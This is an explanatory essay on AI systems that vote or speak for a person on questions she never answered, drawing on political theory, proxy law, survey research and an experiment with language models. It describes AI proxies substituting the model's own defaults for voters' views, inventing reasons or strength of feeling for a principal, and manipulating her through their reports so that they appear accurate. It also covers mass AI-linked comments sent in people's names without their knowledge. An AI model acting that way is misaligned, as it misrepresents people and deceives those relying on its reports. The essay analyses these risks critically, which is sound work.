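# When an AI speaks for a person on questions they never answered: faithful extrapolation and fabrication

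## What is an AI doing when it answers for someone?

An AI representative is a software system that votes, argues or states opinions on behalf of a particular person, called its principal. Most recent designs combine a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, with material about the principal, such as an interview, a set of past votes, or sometimes little more than an age and a level of education. Everything the system has from or about the principal is its record. Researchers have tried such systems in discussions and mock decisions, and some writers want them to cast real votes. Any representative, human or machine, eventually meets a question on which the principal never gave an opinion. Its answer may extend what she has said in a way she would recognise as her own, or it may be invented, and the two kinds of answer can have identical wording.

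Suppose a tenant has told her AI that she wants a new lock on the street door, opposes landlord inspections inside the flats, and supports quiet hours. Her building is now voting on whether to put cameras in the hallways, which she has never discussed, and the AI must vote on her behalf.

### Four routes to the same vote

The AI could be repeating what she said, applying a rule she gave, inferring a view she never stated, or deciding for her.

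The AI can repeat her view only if she has stated one on that exact question. If she had said "vote against the cameras", the AI would report that at the meeting, and the view would clearly be hers. Her record includes such statements on locks, inspections and quiet hours, but none on cameras.

She might instead have given a rule, such as "vote against anything that lets the landlord film us". The AI would then have to find out who will hold the footage. It could get that wrong, but the mistake would be about the cameras and not about her. If her rule were as vague as "vote against anything that invades my privacy", the AI would have to decide whether a hallway is private enough to count, which is what the residents disagree about. It could only do that by guessing how she would see it, so it would be inferring her view rather than applying her rule.

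Her three statements support different inferences about cameras. Someone who objects to landlord inspections may well object to the landlord watching her walk to the stairs. Someone who wants a better lock is presumably worried about who gets into the building, which is a reason to want cameras. She objected to inspections *inside flats*, which may mean she minds less about what happens beyond her own door, or may mean nothing, since nobody had proposed inspecting the hallway. Quiet hours are probably irrelevant, unless she sees cameras as a way to catch people who break them. A competent language model could use this record to write a persuasive paragraph for either vote.

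When the AI decides for her, it judges what would be best for her rather than estimating what she thinks. It weighs the risk of burglary against cost and privacy, concludes that she would be better off without cameras, and votes no. Political theorists call a representative a delegate if they follow the principal's views, and a trustee if they use their own judgment of what serves the principal.

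Condominium owners in Florida already vote under a version of these distinctions. State law bars owners in residential buildings from using a general proxy on most substantive matters but lets them use a limited one (Florida Senate, *718.112 Bylaws*, 2026). The lawyer Joseph Adams explains in *Using Proxies at Membership Meetings* (2020) that the holder of a limited proxy must cast the vote the owner wrote down, while the holder of a general proxy chooses how to vote. The official sample form, the Florida Department of Business and Professional Regulation's *Limited Proxy* (2009), has a section for each. Under "limited powers," the owner must mark her preference on each listed question for her vote on it to count. Under "general powers," she tells the holder to use "best judgment" on other matters that come up.

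The form provides for repeating and for deciding, but it has no box for "vote as you think I would have voted", which is what most people would take the tenant's AI to be doing. Under the statute, an owner can also revoke a proxy whenever she likes, and it lapses after the meeting for which she gave it, or after 90 days at most if the meeting is adjourned. An AI that votes year after year from an old conversation has no such expiry unless somebody builds one in.

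Suppose the AI votes no and reports to the meeting, "She opposes cameras." Any of the four acts could produce that sentence, and the evidence that would show it to be wrong depends on which one did. If the AI was repeating an instruction, anyone can look up the conversation. If it was applying a rule, they can check the rule and find out who holds the footage. If it was inferring her view, somebody has to ask her. If it was deciding for her, her answer would not show that it had voted badly, because it was voting for what it judged good for her and she might be mistaken about that. In that case, though, it should not have reported the vote as her opinion.

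When an AI repeats what the tenant said or applies a clear rule, it can go wrong by mishearing or misreading. Inferring and deciding are harder to check because the AI supplies something that she did not. It extrapolates when it uses her record to state her view on cameras, a question that the record does not answer. It fabricates when it attributes to her a view, a reason or a strength of feeling that the record does not support. A vote needs only a yes or a no, but in a discussion the AI has room to say more. If it says "She strongly opposes cameras because she values her privacy", it has invented the strength and the reason, even if she would have voted no.

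Two other things can produce the answer without drawing on anything particular to her. One is the base rate, the share of a population that gives an answer. If, for example, seven in ten tenants in comparable buildings favoured cameras, "yes" would be the best guess about a tenant of whom nothing else is known. That guess would be right more often than not, but it would be the same for every tenant. The other is the model default, the position a language model takes on a question when it is told nothing about any person. A model with a mild lean towards privacy might vote no for both her and her neighbour. Even a good record may not remove this second influence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers gave agents distinct political positions and the agents drifted back towards the model's own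 leanings as they debated.

Predictions of this impersonal kind can still be useful. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used the choices of 267 Brazilians among 67 policies from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates of 2022. The researchers trained language models on half of the participants and tested them on the other half, describing each person by facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The predictions tended to beat a rule that gave everyone the programme of the candidate on their own political side. But the models saw none of the test participants' own choices, so two people with the same description would get the same prediction. An AI that voted for the tenant this way would vote as people of her age, schooling and politics tend to vote. Its prediction would be a refined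 base rate that took no account of her remark about inspections.

### Accuracy, authority and honest presentation

People often conflate three questions when they argue about AI representatives: whether the answer is accurate, whether the AI had the authority to give it, and whether the AI correctly presents it as a guess or as an instruction from the person.

A case in New Mexico, which may not have involved AI, shows that whether someone authorised a statement is a separate question from whether it matches their views. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, reviewed 17,419 public comments on an air permit for a data centre. Twenty-two of them carried the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and all 22 came from one computer. Several of the officials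 told his office that they "did not write or authorize" the comments. An official who agreed with every word would have the same complaint. Torrez asked the environment department to set aside the comments he had flagged and mark them as unverified. He did not try to work out what the officials thought about the data centre, so whether the comments matched their views remains open.

An AI can also have the authority to answer for someone without knowing the right answer. If the tenant tells her AI, "Vote for me on whatever comes up, I haven't the time", it has permission to vote on cameras, but that permission doesn't make its guess more accurate. Even if it guesses right, it would mislead the meeting if it announced that she had told it she was against cameras when it had only looked up how tenants usually vote. This matters to her neighbours as well as to her, since they may give way to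 an objection somebody actually made but feel free to argue with a predicted one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people care about more than how accurately an AI represents them. Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in different ways. In one version, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion among agents. In another, the participant joined the discussion in person. On average, participants were more satisfied when they took part themselves. Their ratings of whether the agent had represented them accurately, and whether it had said things they would not say, explained virtually none of the gap. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Because these ratings were participants' own judgments after a short exercise, they cannot establish that the agents were accurate. But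 the result suggests that making an agent better at guessing people's views would not by itself give them what they missed by not taking part.

### Who wants AI representatives, and why

Proposals for software that acts as a citizen's political representative go back at least to 2005. Later researchers have taken up one such proposal, augmented democracy. César Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy* describes it as the use of digital twins to let people take part directly in a large number of decisions. A digital twin here is a model given one person's data so that it can answer new questions as that person would. In Hidalgo's scheme, the twin predicts how its user would vote on a bill before parliament. Its record includes what he calls active data, such as questionnaires and the user's corrections of earlier mistakes, and passive data, such as reading habits, purchases and social media activity.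 If the tenant once bought a doorbell camera, her twin could treat the purchase as evidence of her views on hallway cameras, though she never offered it as an opinion.

Hidalgo proposes all this because he thinks people lack the time and attention to take part, and he argues that faster communication alone has not brought them in. Madrid let residents propose and vote on public investment, including €30 million in one round, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that put senate bills to the public for more than a decade got a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo also wanted trials of augmented democracy to be unofficial and non-binding. In such a trial, a wrong prediction about the cameras does the tenant very little harm because she sees it and corrects it.

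Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They write that representative democracy exists because "we can't all be in the room for every decision", and that elected officials already extrapolate from the coarse signals voters send them. An AI proxy could work from much finer signals. It would not need to consult a voter whose past behaviour clearly indicates her position, and could ask her when it was not confident. They concede that an AI might be wrong when it extrapolates from one answer to another, and suggest that it check its guesses with the voter and learn how often it needs to consult her.

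Their two conditions are less similar than they look. An AI might be highly confident about the tenant's vote merely because nearly all tenants vote the same way, even if her own past behaviour indicated nothing about how she would vote.

Other proposals differ in how much authority they give the AI. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) would assign every citizen an agent that votes on each piece of legislation. The citizen would decide how much freedom the agent has and when to step in. Lavi treats errors and bias as problems that engineers must solve before anyone uses the scheme, so her argument for it assumes the agents are accurate. The economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli, whose idea Swissinfo reported, want digital twins to vote in a first round of a referendum, with public, non-binding results that everyone can discuss. In *Habermolt* (2026), Low and colleagues describe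 an agent that takes part when its principal cannot, and warn that it brings failure modes that nobody yet understands well.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, reject the whole approach. They want AI to summarise debates, translate, and help citizens put their views into words, but leave the decisions to them. They argue that people change their minds and learn to justify themselves by taking part, and that a machine cannot do this for them. Their version of the tenant's AI would explain the camera proposal and then wait for her to reply, so it would not invent a vote for her. But if she works nights and never replies, she has no vote, and Hidalgo's figures from Madrid give some reason to doubt that making participation easier would get her to take part. Much of the disagreement is about whether it is worse for her to have no vote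 or to have one that may not reflect her views.

The main worry about AI representatives is that people will count a made-up voice as a real one. Something like this may already have happened in southern California. In June 2025 the region's air quality board was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, and more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan came through a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted *Los Angeles Times* story. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reported that staff wrote to 172 of the people named on the comments. Of the five who answered, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. The board rejected the plan seven to five.

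Five replies are too few to show what share of the 20,000 letters was false, and it is unclear what part AI played in writing them. The board was also under other pressure, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. Still, insiders at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote.

In *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, Tom Sanchez (2026) calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, because every voter is registered, officials count each vote once, and nobody can produce 20,000 ballots overnight. A vote cast by an AI with the right to vote for a tenant would pass all of these checks, since she exists, lives in the building, and is entitled to that one vote. But the tally would not show whether the "no" came from her, from tenants in general, or from the model default. If forty tenants use the same model and none has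 ever mentioned cameras, the tally could contain the model default forty times.

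## What does a representative owe a person who gave no instruction?

Elected representatives regularly vote on matters their voters never raised, and political theorists have long argued about how they should decide. Most of that argument is about representatives who know what their voters want and think they are wrong. The tenant's AI has a different problem. It does not know what she thinks about cameras, and some of the most famous theories give little help with that.

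### Burke's judgment and Pitkin's explanation

In November 1774, Bristol elected Edmund Burke as one of its two members of the House of Commons. The other member had told voters that their instructions should bind their representatives. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke told them that their instructions should not be binding. He spoke at the end of the poll, when he had already won the seat, so the voters could do little about it.

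Burke agreed that voters' wishes should carry "great weight" with their representative, who should always put their interest before his own. But Burke argued that the representative also owes them his judgment, and that giving it up to follow their opinion would be a betrayal rather than a service. Burke conceded that the voters' will should prevail if government were a matter of will. But he thought it was a matter of reason, and members of Parliament reason by listening to arguments, so people perhaps three hundred miles away should not fix the conclusion before anyone had debated it. He also held that Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, so a member should not promote a local wish that was plainly bad for everybody else.

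Edmund Burke thought a representative should use his own judgment whether or not voters had instructed him. To him, a voter's silence hardly matters, because it only gives the representative one fewer opinion to weigh. Later theorists call this kind of representative a trustee and use Burke as their standard example.

Burke's argument mostly doesn't apply to an AI that represents one person. The tenant gave the AI only her own vote, so it shouldn't trade her interest against the good of the whole building. Burke said voters might be three hundred miles from the debate, but the AI can reach the tenant by phone. He also conceded that the voters' will should prevail where a question is a matter of will, and whether to have a camera outside one's own front door largely is. His case also depends on whose judgment is used. Burke called his own judgment a trust for which he was "deeply answerable",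 and voters could at least assess him. A language model's judgment may be only the model default, which the tenant has never examined.

His point about hearing the arguments still holds. If the landlord admits at the meeting that a security firm will keep the footage for a year, the AI has learned something she doesn't know, and it would be foolish to vote as if it hadn't. In 1774 he took this as a reason to let the member decide, but it is now at least as good a reason to send her a message.

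A strict delegate acts only on explicit instructions, so without any, they can only abstain or go back and ask. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the book most later theorists define their views against, argued that neither following a mandate nor acting independently fully explains representation. Someone who regularly did the opposite of what people wanted would not be representing them, and someone who merely passed on their orders would not be acting for them. Many positions fit within those limits, and Pitkin thought a writer's choice among them depends on broader beliefs about politics, such as how capable ordinary people are compared with those who govern them.

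She also distinguished several meanings of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. The view she called formalistic concerns how the representative got the position (authorisation) and who can call them to account (accountability). It contains no standard for judging how well the representative does the job. A tenant who signs a proxy form authorises someone to vote, but the signature doesn't establish whether that person will vote well. Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented, which is roughly what the builder of a digital twin is after. But even a perfect likeness of the tenant would not settle whether the AI should do what the likeness does.

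Pitkin's own account is the substantive one. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, quotes her definition, on which a representative serves other people's interest and does so "in a manner responsive to them". The represented need not have a wish on every question, but they must be able to form one, and the representative must be ready to respond when they do. If their wishes conflict with their interest, the representative owes them an explanation of why, and should not stay at odds with them without a good one. So the AI may vote on a question the tenant never answered, but only in her interest, and only if she can find out and object and it can explain its vote to her.

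A duty to explain votes is a weaker safeguard when the representative is an AI than when it is a politician. A politician who will have to defend an unpopular vote to a hall full of voters has a reason to think twice before casting it. A language model can easily produce a fluent defence of either vote on the cameras, so the tenant learns very little from the fact that it has one. Her chance to object therefore matters more. If the AI casts a final vote on Tuesday evening and tells her on Wednesday, her objection can affect only later votes.

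### Choosing a representative and leaving it alone

In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2005) describes voters choosing a representative who already shares their goals, then leaving that person to act. She calls this gyroscopic representation because the representative keeps to an internal course. Such a representative need not take orders, as a delegate would, or know better than the voters, as a trustee would. The voters change the legislature by choosing who sits in it, without changing the representative's mind.

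Mansbridge distinguishes gyroscopic representation from trusteeship. In her account, a trustee stands above the beneficiary, as in a financial trust, which people set up on the assumption that the beneficiary should not get hold of the money. Gyroscopic representatives often present themselves as "just like" their voters, which she notes Burke did not do.

A representative may follow their own convictions on a new question, where voters have given no instruction, because the voters chose them for those convictions. Mansbridge attaches two conditions to this. The representative must want, for reasons of their own, to act much as the voters would like, and the voters must have good information about those reasons or about the past conduct that reveals them.

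The tenant's AI currently meets neither condition. Forty tenants who use the same model have not each found a like-minded representative, and probably none of them checked whether it tends to favor surveillance. A tenants' association could come closer to what Mansbridge has in mind by offering one agent that puts privacy first and another that puts security first, each with a published voting record, and letting tenants choose. The chosen agent's vote on cameras would then have a claim to legitimacy without anyone having to guess what this tenant thinks. On Mansbridge's account, Europeans often do something similar when they choose a party for its direction and leave it to work out the details.

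Mansbridge would also keep monitoring light where representatives are honest and competent. She borrows a distinction between "police patrols", which check everything, and "fire alarms", which rely on affected people to complain. The tenant can remove her AI far more easily than voters can remove a politician, but a fire alarm works only if somebody notices the problem, and a person who delegates her votes because she works nights is unlikely to read the minutes. Mansbridge worries that even with perfectly public-spirited representatives, people would leave everything to them and lose the ability to judge for themselves. Enríquez and colleagues make a similar objection to AI representatives in general. Mansbridge's remedy is what she calls deliberative accountability, in which the representative explains, the people represented respond, and each learns from the other.

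In 2003, she had described gyroscopic representation alongside three other kinds. In promissory representation, the politician makes campaign promises and then keeps or breaks them. This model gives no guidance on questions the promises didn't cover. In surrogate representation, a legislator speaks for people in other districts, who cannot vote for or against that legislator. In anticipatory representation, the politician does what they expect voters to approve of at the next election.

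Anticipation is probably the easiest of the four for an engineer to turn into software. The tenant may have no view on cameras today, but she will have some reaction when she learns how her AI voted, and a developer could train it to predict that reaction. But the AI also writes the report she reacts to. If it describes a yes vote as "making sure nobody can follow you in from the street", it could win approval from a tenant who would have voted no herself. The AI would then seem to have predicted her views accurately when it had in fact persuaded her.

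Andrew Rehfeld's *Representation Rethought* (2009) argues that the labels "delegate" and "trustee" bundle together three separate choices: whose good the representative pursues, whose judgment they rely on, and how responsive they are to the threat of punishment. Burke pursued the nation's good, relied on his own judgment, and would not let the threat of losing his seat sway him. But a representative could use their own judgment for the good of Bristol alone, or follow orders with re-election in mind. With two options for each choice, there are eight possible types, and the familiar labels cover only two.

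One of these choices is easy for the tenant's AI, which should pursue her good because she is its only principal. Another scarcely arises, because the AI has no seat to lose and, if she deletes it, the loss falls on the developer. The remaining choice is whose judgment to rely on. Because she gave no instruction, the AI can't rely on her judgment directly, only on its own judgment of what hers would be. It therefore uses the model's reasoning whether it tries to be a faithful delegate, estimating how she would vote, or acts as a trustee, working out what would be good for her. If the model leans towards privacy, that can bias either estimate.

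### When representatives help to make the views they report

Saward objects that the theories so far treat the people represented as already having interests or opinions, and ask what the representative should do about them. Both the delegate and the trustee, he argues, need "a fixed, knowable set of interests" to work from, and none is available. Anyone who represents a constituency has to portray its character and needs in a certain way, and could always have portrayed them differently. In his view, representation consists of claims that somebody makes and others accept or reject, and they remain claims even if the person making them wins an election.

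In his scheme for these claims, a maker puts forward a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent, and offers all this to an audience. In the tenant's case, the maker is the company that built the AI, or the AI itself when it composes the statement. The subject is the AI as her spokesman. The object is the tenant as the statement portrays her, say a private person who dislikes surveillance. The referent is the actual woman, who is at work. The audience is her neighbours at the meeting. When the AI tells them "She opposes cameras because she values her privacy", they have only its portrayal of her to go on.

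Such claims can fail if the audience rejects them. Saward notes that in the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the British people as deeply worried about immigration, and much of the audience did not accept the picture. A claim has to draw on ideas that the audience already recognises, so its maker cannot invent at will. The people portrayed can always answer back ("who are you to tell me what I want?"), which Saward calls "reading back". He also warns that a claim can silence those it portrays, by taking over their voice and making it seem unnecessary for them to turn up.

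The political theorist Lisa Disch makes a similar point in her book *Making Constituencies*. Nearly everyone accepts that representatives should respond to what their constituents want, which she calls the bedrock norm. In a passage quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), she objects that the norm presupposes that "citizens form and fix their preferences prior to engaging with political institutions". Disch thinks representation helps to bring people into politics, partly by giving them something to be for or against, and she does not see its influence on their preferences as a problem to fix. The tenant might form a view on cameras only when somebody at a meeting says that people who object to inspections should also object to cameras.

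If that is right, "faithful" cannot mean matching an opinion she already held, at least on a question like this one. Her agreement with the AI's account of her views is an unreliable test, because the account itself may have persuaded her. Disch would judge a system of representation by how readily it lets people contest the claims made about them, and that seems a better test for the tenant's AI. On this view, the AI is faithful if it built its claim from things she had told it and presented the claim as a proposal she could still reject. It can meet both requirements even if she had no view on cameras beforehand, but it meets neither if it votes without telling her, however good its guess.

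The argument is also weaker for one person than for a constituency. Saward is writing about large groups whose members want conflicting things, so any single description has to leave most of them out. Much about one tenant is plain fact. She opposed landlord inspections inside the flats, and if her AI told the meeting that she welcomes them, no theory of representation would justify the statement. The idea that representatives shape views therefore does not excuse fabrication about what is in the record. It applies when the AI goes beyond the record and infers her view on cameras from her view on inspections.

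In another respect, her position is worse than a voter's. A politician's rivals describe the same voters differently, and the voters can compare those descriptions. She has only one AI, so she probably sees only one description of herself, if it shows her any.

### Spokesmen whom nobody appointed

The philosopher Linda Alcoff's essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) examines what goes wrong when people speak for others who never elected or authorised them, especially when the speaker is more privileged. Listeners take words differently depending on who says them, and a confident, privileged speaker can strengthen the arrangement that keeps the others from being heard. Alcoff does not conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because silence also has effects and may leave a wrong unchallenged. She asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position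 affects what they say, whether they are accountable for it, and what their speaking does to the people concerned.

Both points apply to the hallway vote. If the AI abstains and the cameras pass by one vote, its abstention helped put them where the tenant walks every night. But if it speaks for her fluently at every meeting, the neighbours have less reason to find a time when she can come. Alcoff's question about motives has to be put to the people who built and deployed the AI, who may have wanted her views represented or may only have wanted a quorum.

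Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) is about informal political representatives, people who were not elected or appointed but whom an audience treats as speaking for a group. Her examples include Martin Luther King Jr. and a neighbour who speaks up at a school board meeting. Because the audience's treatment makes them representatives, people can end up in the role without asking for it. Representatives can affect how others treat the group, and Salkin argues that this power gives them duties to the group, which grow as the power does.

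This matters for an AI because it rules out the excuse that the person never authorised it to speak for her. Suppose the tenant installed her AI only to take notes. Someone at the meeting asks it what she would think about cameras, it offers a guess, and the chairman writes "flat 12: against". She didn't authorise this, and the software's terms of use may even forbid it. On Salkin's account, the AI has still become her representative, because the meeting treated it as one. Salkin's theory is about human beings, who can understand a duty and feel bound by it, so for an AI the duty would have to fall on whoever designed it to answer such questions, and perhaps on the chairman as well.

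The same thing can happen on a larger scale. If she is the only night worker represented at the meeting, the neighbours may take the AI's guess as what night workers in general think, and the AI would then be representing people who have never heard of it.

### Asking a model to be a delegate, then a trustee

Political theorists can describe what a trustee should do, but it takes an experiment to find out what a language model does when asked to act as one. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran one in *From Delegates to Trustees*, using Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

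The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, each with a biography covering details such as age, work, income, religion and party. They listed ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination for schoolchildren. They also wrote a reversed version of each policy to see whether the wording affected the vote. To find each model's defaults, they asked it whether each policy would benefit society as a whole, without describing a voter.

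In the delegate condition the model read a biography and predicted that person's vote. In the trustee condition it did not predict a vote at all. It scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for that person if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The team used two formulas. One takes six scores, u₀ to u₅, for successive five-year periods, and adds them up with a discount:

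U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the years from 25 to 30 count as much as the next five. At α = 0.5 they count for one thirty-second as much. The other formula uses just two scores:

U(α) = α × u(short term) + (1 − α) × u(long term)

Here a high α gives more weight to the short term, the reverse of its effect in the first formula. In both cases the trustee votes yes if passing has a higher total than failing.

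Maria, one of the invented voters, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored passing the policy at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and failing it at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. With these scores, the formula yields a no if the researchers give the short term more than half the weight and a yes if they give it less.

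Another invented Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it gave her scores of 85 and 90 with the pension and 50 and 40 without it. Both scores are higher with the pension, so she votes yes however α weights the future. Her vote changed because the question changed from what she would choose to what would benefit her.

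Across all the invented voters, trustee votes on the contested policies moved towards each model's default position. The figures below are the shares of votes that matched that default when the trustee was weighted heavily towards the long term.

| Model | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

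Averaged over the four models, support for increasing immigration into the United States rose from 59% to 92%. Some of that increase depends on the wording. When the statement proposed to limit or reduce immigration, the share of votes against it rose from about 70% to about 88%, a much smaller shift in the same direction.

The votes cast for invented Republicans shifted most. On contested policies, they matched the default 19% of the time when the models acted as delegates and nearly 62% when they acted as trustees. The match rose from 78% to 81% for independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats, so the gap between the two parties shrank from 73 points to 24. Such a trustee may disregard a voter's unusual view. Votes for people earning under $50,000 also shifted much more than votes for those earning over $100,000.

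On the settled questions, the same prompts moved votes closer to expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% among Republican profiles. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between the two roles. A delegate preserves the voter's autonomy but may vote against well-supported policy. A trustee makes better-informed choices on settled questions but brings the model's bias to contested ones.

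But the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on almost every settled question. The gain in expertise and the drift into bias may well be the same shift towards those defaults, which is welcome on one set of policies but not the other. An AI deciding about hallway cameras couldn't tell whether it was adding expertise or bias, because there is no expert consensus to check its decision against.

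The design cannot rule out another explanation, that the model was scoring personal benefit without bias. Pensions, healthcare and housing do help people who are short of money, so an unbiased model would favour them for poorer voters whatever its default. The minimum wage offers a small test, because Claude Sonnet's default was to oppose an increase. As a trustee it moved away from that default and supported the increase for 72% of the voters, up from 64%. That looks more like a response to the voters' financial interests than like bias. Personal benefit is a harder explanation to apply to the immigration result, since it isn't obvious why more immigration would personally benefit 92% of Americans.

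GPT-4o mini was hardly usable as a trustee. It backed raising tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters, yet also backed keeping them low on behalf of all of them. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak to produce stable scores. An AI with the same fault would vote for or against cameras on the tenant's behalf depending on how the landlord phrased the motion.

In Rehfeld's terms, the experiment varies less than its title suggests. The trustee here pursues one person's good, whereas Burke's trustee pursued the nation's, and no voter can punish either the delegate or the trustee. The delegate guesses from a biography instead of following instructions, and in Margaret's case it reasoned largely from her being a "staunch Republican". Since none of the 100 voters exists, nobody can check whether that guess was right, or whether Margaret would have wanted the pension if she had seen both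 arguments. The experiment was also not designed to address what people would want on reflection.

Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that using invented voters and only American policies limits what they can conclude, and they call for tests with real people. They also argue that designers who make an AI behave like a trustee should tell its users, and they warn that many such trustees together would give a great deal of power to the companies that provide the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all four models in the study, so the percentages describe systems that few people would now choose as a representative. The model calls for the whole experiment cost about $500, so repeating it with current models would be cheap. Most of the expense would come from finding real voters and asking them which of the two votes they would want cast in their name.

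## Is there a fact about what the person would have said?

Researchers can check a model's guesses against real voters only if those voters have opinions. A tenant who has never thought about hallway cameras may have no view on them. Survey researchers encountered this problem long before anyone proposed a digital twin, when they asked the same people the same questions twice and got different answers.

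### When the same person gives two answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse guessed that about 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side, though he had no repeated interviews with them.

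Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had just been changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion on each question and most of the others answered more or less at random. Such random answers are now called non-attitudes. He tested the idea on a question remote from most people's lives, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. The data fitted almost perfectly, and he estimated that fewer than one in five people had a real opinion. Other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds.

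A little arithmetic shows how misleading a consistent answer could be if he was right. If a share s of people always give the same answer and the rest toss a fair coin each time, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

s must be 0.3 for this to equal 65%. So 30% of people would have a real opinion, and another 35% would match their earlier answer by luck. More than half of those who looked consistent would have no real opinion.

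Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. Survey questions are vague, he argued, so a person with a steady opinion may have trouble fitting it to the answers on offer. In the simplest version of this idea, each answer x is a true opinion p plus an error u:

x = p + u

If the opinion stays put and the errors are independent, the correlation between any two interviews is

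var(p) / (var(p) + var(u))

where "var" is the variance, a measure of how much something differs from person to person or from one answer to the next. The formula does not contain the time between interviews. It therefore predicts that answers four years apart will match as well as answers two years apart, which is the pattern that had led Converse to his coin-tossers. When Achen estimated the error and corrected for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

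Converse and Achen disagreed about whose answers are unstable. Converse found that people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave answers on it that were almost as stable as party loyalty, so the same wording evidently worked well enough for people who cared. Achen found that people differed only slightly in how erratic their answers were. He also pointed out that Converse had reworded the questions for members of Congress because the simple versions were hard to answer.

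If Achen is right, the tenant has opinions that her answers measure imprecisely, and an AI representative could recover them by collecting more answers and averaging out the errors. If Converse is right and she is one of the coin-tossers, she has no opinion for the AI to recover, however many answers it collects.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, took a position between the two, arguing that most people hold reasons for and against most policies, which they called considerations. A person answers a question by averaging whichever considerations come to mind, and recent events or earlier questions make some more likely to do so. In one of their 1987 interviews, a teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because education was in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and never mentioned education.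 On Zaller and Feldman's account, neither answer was random, and the teacher need not have changed their mind.

Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers asked beforehand whether Russia should admit American reporters. In Zaller and Feldman's own survey, interviewers asked some people to say what came to mind about an issue before they answered. On each of three issues, roughly three-quarters of these people showed some conflict, for example by giving reasons on both sides.

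If this is how people answer, the tenant has a tendency rather than a position. Suppose 60% of the considerations in her head count against cameras. She says no 60% of the time if she answers from one picked at random, and about 73% of the time if nine come to mind and she goes with the majority. Even an AI with a complete list of her considerations could predict her answer from a single one correctly only 60% of the time, unless it also had information about what she had just been reading.

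By this reasoning, people who think harder before they answer should give steadier answers. Zaller and Feldman expected this result but did not find it. Among the less politically aware, the correlation between answers a month apart on government job guarantees was 0.68 with ordinary questioning and 0.45 when people had to discuss the question first. The two groups are not fully comparable, though, because the ordinary version let people with no interest in the issue opt out. On average, 38% of the less aware gave no opinion in that version, against 4% in the other, so the less interested had largely removed themselves from only the first group.

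But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, in which asking people to explain their attitudes made their reports less reliable. This may be because explaining drew their attention to their thoughts and away from their feelings. An AI that interviews the tenant at length about her reasons may not get a better record than one that briefly asks how she feels.

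### Preferences that people make on the spot

All of these researchers assume that people bring something with them to the question, if only a stock of reasons. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews two decades of experiments suggesting that the way someone asks can help to create the preference. The best-known ones involve gambles. At the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

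| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between them. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the riskier one higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one.

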